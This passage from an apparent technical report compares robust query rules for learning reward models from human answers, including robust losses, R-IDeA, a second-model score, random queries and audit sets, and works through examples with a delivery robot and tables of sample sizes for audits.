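| Linear regression, 10 queries | 0.548 | 0.573 | 0.499 | 0.480 |
| Drug concentration, 5 queries | 0.516 | 0.424 | 0.399 | 0.367 |
| Locating two signal sources, 30 queries | 0.124 | 0.065 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Preferences between baskets of goods, 10 queries | 0.205 | 0.155 | 0.189 | 0.150 |

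In the first three problems, the robust loss accounts for most of the improvement. Switching from EIG to Gibbs EIG clearly improves results further for drug concentration, but the gains in the other two could be due to chance.

The preference problem is the closest to this report's subject. A simulated person compares two baskets of three goods on a sliding scale, and the system infers how they value each good. Random queries did about as well as Gibbs EIG, given standard errors of about 0.012. When the model was right, random queries had the lowest error, 0.131, compared with 0.139 for Gibbs EIG and 0.144 for ordinary EIG with Bayes' rule.

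When the model was correct, the robust loss worsened results for drug concentration, where the MMD tripled from 0.111 to 0.348, but improved them for linear regression, where it fell from 0.134 to 0.077. This improvement was probably because the prior was far from the truth and learning was faster with the robust loss. With a noise variance of 1, unweighted score matching gives each answer twice the weight that Bayes' rule does.

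Score matching requires a derivative with respect to the answer, so it doesn't work for yes-or-no answers. The remaining options for Bradley–Terry queries are the log-likelihood with a smaller learning rate ω, or losses with an extra parameter that is hard to choose. The learning rate is also hard to set, because most methods for choosing it need data that the system hasn't collected yet. In maximin design, α is hard to set for the same reason.

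### R-IDeA

Tang and colleagues keep Bayes' rule and change only the choice of query. Their rule, R-IDeA, looks for queries that are representative, informative and "de-amplifying". It multiplies three factors:

score(Q) = EIG(Q) × [ 1 − λ D(H + Q) / D(H) ] × S( (|f̂(Q) − g(Q)| − τ) / κ )

H is the set of queries asked so far, and D is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between H and the test distribution, which describes the questions that will matter later. The second factor is therefore larger for queries that make H more representative of that distribution. S is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. f̂ is the learned model, and g is a stand-in for f̄, the best available model.

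The third factor comes from the cross term in the error decomposition and is meant to find queries where f̂ errs from f̄ in the same direction as f̄ errs from the truth. The two errors add up there, and an answer pulls f̂ back towards f̄. Since f̄ is unknown, the system trains g to fit the answers so far while staying at least τ away from f̂, and favours queries where g and f̂ are far apart.

Tang and colleagues state that a large enough gap between f̂ and f̄ guarantees a de-amplifying query, but this is true only if the two errors have the same sign. If f̄ is 1 too low on some question and f̂ is 10 above f̄, the gap is large but the errors partly cancel. A simpler reason for the factor to work is that it sends queries to places where two models that fit the data disagree.

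In a test that fitted a straight line to quadratic data, combining the first two factors worked better than EIG alone or random queries, and adding the third improved the result further. Replacing g with the true best line made little difference, so g was a good enough stand-in for that line in this test.

When Barlas and colleagues used R-IDeA as a baseline, its MMD on linear regression with outliers was 0.721, worse than ordinary EIG's 0.548. R-IDeA updates by Bayes' rule, so nothing reduces the influence of a bad answer. With a correct model, it matched EIG on linear regression (0.128 against 0.134) but did worse on the signal sources, where its MMD was 0.094 and EIG's was practically zero. Barlas and colleagues suspect this was because R-IDeA had to choose from a fixed grid of locations.

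The methods in these tests address different errors. Barlas and colleagues studied outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, whereas fitting a line to a curve assumes the wrong shape. A developer who suspects that the reward model lacks a feature has more reason to try R-IDeA than a robust loss.

### Scoring queries with a second model

Catanach and Das (2023), in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*, proposed two measures that evaluate a query without assuming the working model is correct. One of these, expected generalised information gain, measures how far an answer moves the system's beliefs towards those of someone who knows the process that generates the answers. As Abdulsamad and colleagues point out, nobody can compute this directly, so the developer must specify a wider class of models that contains the true one.

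For example, suppose the delivery robot assumes that its user answers the table question correctly 90% of the time, but the user is in a hurry and is right only 60% of the time. After one answer, the robot gives the favoured hypothesis a probability of 0.9, while a well-informed observer gives it 0.6. Seen from the observer's beliefs, the robot's gain is

0.6 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = −0.42 bits

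The robot's own EIG for the question is 0.53 bits, but on average the answer leaves it worse off. A better choice is a question that the user answers correctly 70% of the time, where the robot also assumes 70%. That question is worth 0.12 bits by either measure.

Expected discriminatory information measures how well a query can reveal that the model is wrong. Suppose the robot considers only speed and furniture, while the second model also considers quiet. The motor question has an EIG of zero under the robot's model. The robot predicts "yes" with probability 0.9, but the probability is 0.1 for a user who wants quiet. If the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, the motor question scores 2.5 bits. The table question scores zero because the robot and the second model both predict 50:50.

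A developer who has thought of quiet could add it to the robot's model as a third hypothesis. If all three hypotheses are equally probable, ordinary EIG is 0.48 bits for the motor question and 0.35 bits for the table question, so the robot would ask about the motor without the discriminatory measure. That measure is more useful when the second model is too slow to use for every update, or when the approximate posterior tends to lose a possibility that the model contains.

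### The same rules with a faulty posterior

All of these scores take the current posterior as input. The table shows three of them for the delivery robot, with α and ω set to 0.5 and the log-likelihood as the loss.

| Score, in bits | Table question, correct 50:50 beliefs | Table question, wrongly 99:1 | Motor question, quiet lost from the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG | 0.53 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Maximin | 0.32 | 0.011 | 0 |
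| Gibbs EIG | 0.19 | 0.008 | 0 |

Neither robust score corrects the overconfidence at 99:1. In the last column, the posterior gives quiet zero probability and the remaining hypotheses agree, so every choice of α or ω gives zero. Nature can't restore quiet, because the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives probability to something p rules out. R-IDeA also gives the question zero, because it multiplies its other factors by EIG. The discriminatory measure still gives 2.5 bits, because its second model includes quiet even when the posterior doesn't.

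Dropped correlations also remain a problem. In the two-weight example, the maximin score multiplies both queries' variances by α, so the queries still tie under mean-field inference.

A robust score can make premature stopping worse. With an exact posterior, the system that learns a single weight stops after 24 questions under EIG but after only 15 under the maximin score with α = 0.1, because the maximin score falls below the stopping threshold sooner. If the approximation understates the variance tenfold, the system stops after two questions under EIG and before the first under the maximin score. A developer who adopts a robust score therefore also has to lower the stopping threshold.

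Weighted score matching can discard good data when the system is overconfident. An earlier recipe sets c to the standard deviation of the predicted answer. In the linear regression, this standard deviation shrank before the system had learned where the answers lay, so the system treated good answers as outliers. With a correct model, the MMD was 0.94, compared with 0.08 when c followed a slower fixed schedule. A posterior that was too narrow because of approximation would cause the same problem.

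The published tests provide little evidence about the effect of posterior approximation error. Abdulsamad and colleagues used models with exact posteriors and simulated one round of design at a time, so errors could not build up across rounds. The main experiments by Tang and colleagues compare query rules, not posterior approximations.

Barlas and colleagues used mean-field variational inference for three of their problems, including the preference one, and Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) for the signal sources. They compared the two methods on the signal sources, using ordinary EIG and a correct model. MCMC brought the MMD close to zero, while variational inference did not reduce it. They didn't repeat this comparison with Gibbs EIG. The MCMC runs with Gibbs EIG took about 14 hours for 30 queries, or 28 minutes per query, which is too long for a person to wait.

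This casts doubt on the preference result. Random queries may have done well there because the mean-field posterior ranked queries badly, as it did in the Naval experiment by Foong and colleagues. The search over six-dimensional pairs of baskets may also have missed the best queries. A run with a more accurate posterior could help tell these explanations apart.

### Mixing in random queries

A random draw doesn't use the posterior, so posterior error can't bias it away from a neglected topic. It also requires no α, ω or second model, only a pool that resembles the questions the reward model will face. If the model and posterior are good, random draws lose some of the gain from active selection, roughly in proportion to their share of the questions. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, EIG raised the ensemble's learning score by 0.12, so making a fifth of the questions random might reduce that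 gain by about 0.02.

The system still learns from the answers to random queries through the same model and approximation. As with forced exploration, these answers can't help a robot that has permanently ruled out quiet, though a later analysis could use them. Random queries therefore protect better against badly chosen data than against a bad update.

### Keeping a random audit set

A developer can measure the model's error directly with an audit set. Before querying starts, the developer draws questions at random from the pool, collects the answers, and keeps them out of both the query rule and the training. The unweighted average error on these questions is an unbiased estimate of the error on the pool. The simulations above use a similar check, which is easy there because the experimenters know the truth.

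People's answers are noisy, so even a perfect reward model would get some of them wrong. A model's accuracy can be compared with its own probabilities. If it gives the options it predicts an average probability of 0.8, it should predict 80% of the choices correctly.

Suppose a model's probabilities imply that it will predict 80% of answers correctly, but it really predicts only 70%, and the audit set has 100 questions. If the probabilities were right, the number of correct predictions would be binomial with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 4. An alarm set at 72 or fewer correct predictions would then go off by mistake 3.4% of the time. At the true rate of 70%, it would go off 70% of the time, so with 100 labels it would miss the shortfall in almost one case in three.

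For a false-alarm rate of 5% and a 90% chance of detection, the number of labels needed is approximately

n = [ (1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

where p₀ is the accuracy the model predicts for itself and p₁ is its real accuracy.

| Predicted accuracy | Real accuracy | Audit labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | About 40 |
| 80% | 70% | About 155 |
| 80% | 75% | About 590 |
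| 80% | 78% | About 3,500 |

A language-model developer who collects 20,000 comparisons can set aside 590 of them, or 3%, for an audit, but a robot that asks its user only 60 questions can't set aside 155. If the robot used ten audit questions and raised an alarm when its reward model got five or fewer right, it would have a 62% chance of catching a model that is no better than guessing. A manufacturer could pool the audits of many users to find a fault in the method, but not in one person's reward model.

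Audits are poor at finding rare faults. Suppose the model's accuracy drops from 80% to 10% on 1% of pairs. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points, and detecting that would take about 28,000 labels. If the developer can identify the affected kind of pair in advance, auditing a separate random sample of such pairs would take far fewer labels. An audit also misses any fault that the people answering overlook, because it checks the model against their answers.

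Total accuracy, like a calibration test, can hide errors that cancel out. Comparing predicted and actual choices within groups of questions helps reveal them, but each group then needs its own sample.

A failed audit doesn't identify the cause. The developer can refit the same answers with a slower, more accurate posterior and test the new reward model on the same audit questions. A clear improvement would suggest that the approximation caused the failure. If nothing changes, the model may be wrong, or the query rule may never have selected the questions whose answers were needed. Training on a fresh random sample could distinguish between these two explanations, but this requires more labels.

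Scores on the audit set can guide the choice of α, ω or the share of random queries, and no other method sets them reliably. The final check then needs a second set, because settings chosen for their score on the first will tend to look better there than elsewhere. In iterated training, the audit set also has to be redrawn when a new policy starts writing the responses, because the old questions no longer represent what the reward model will score.
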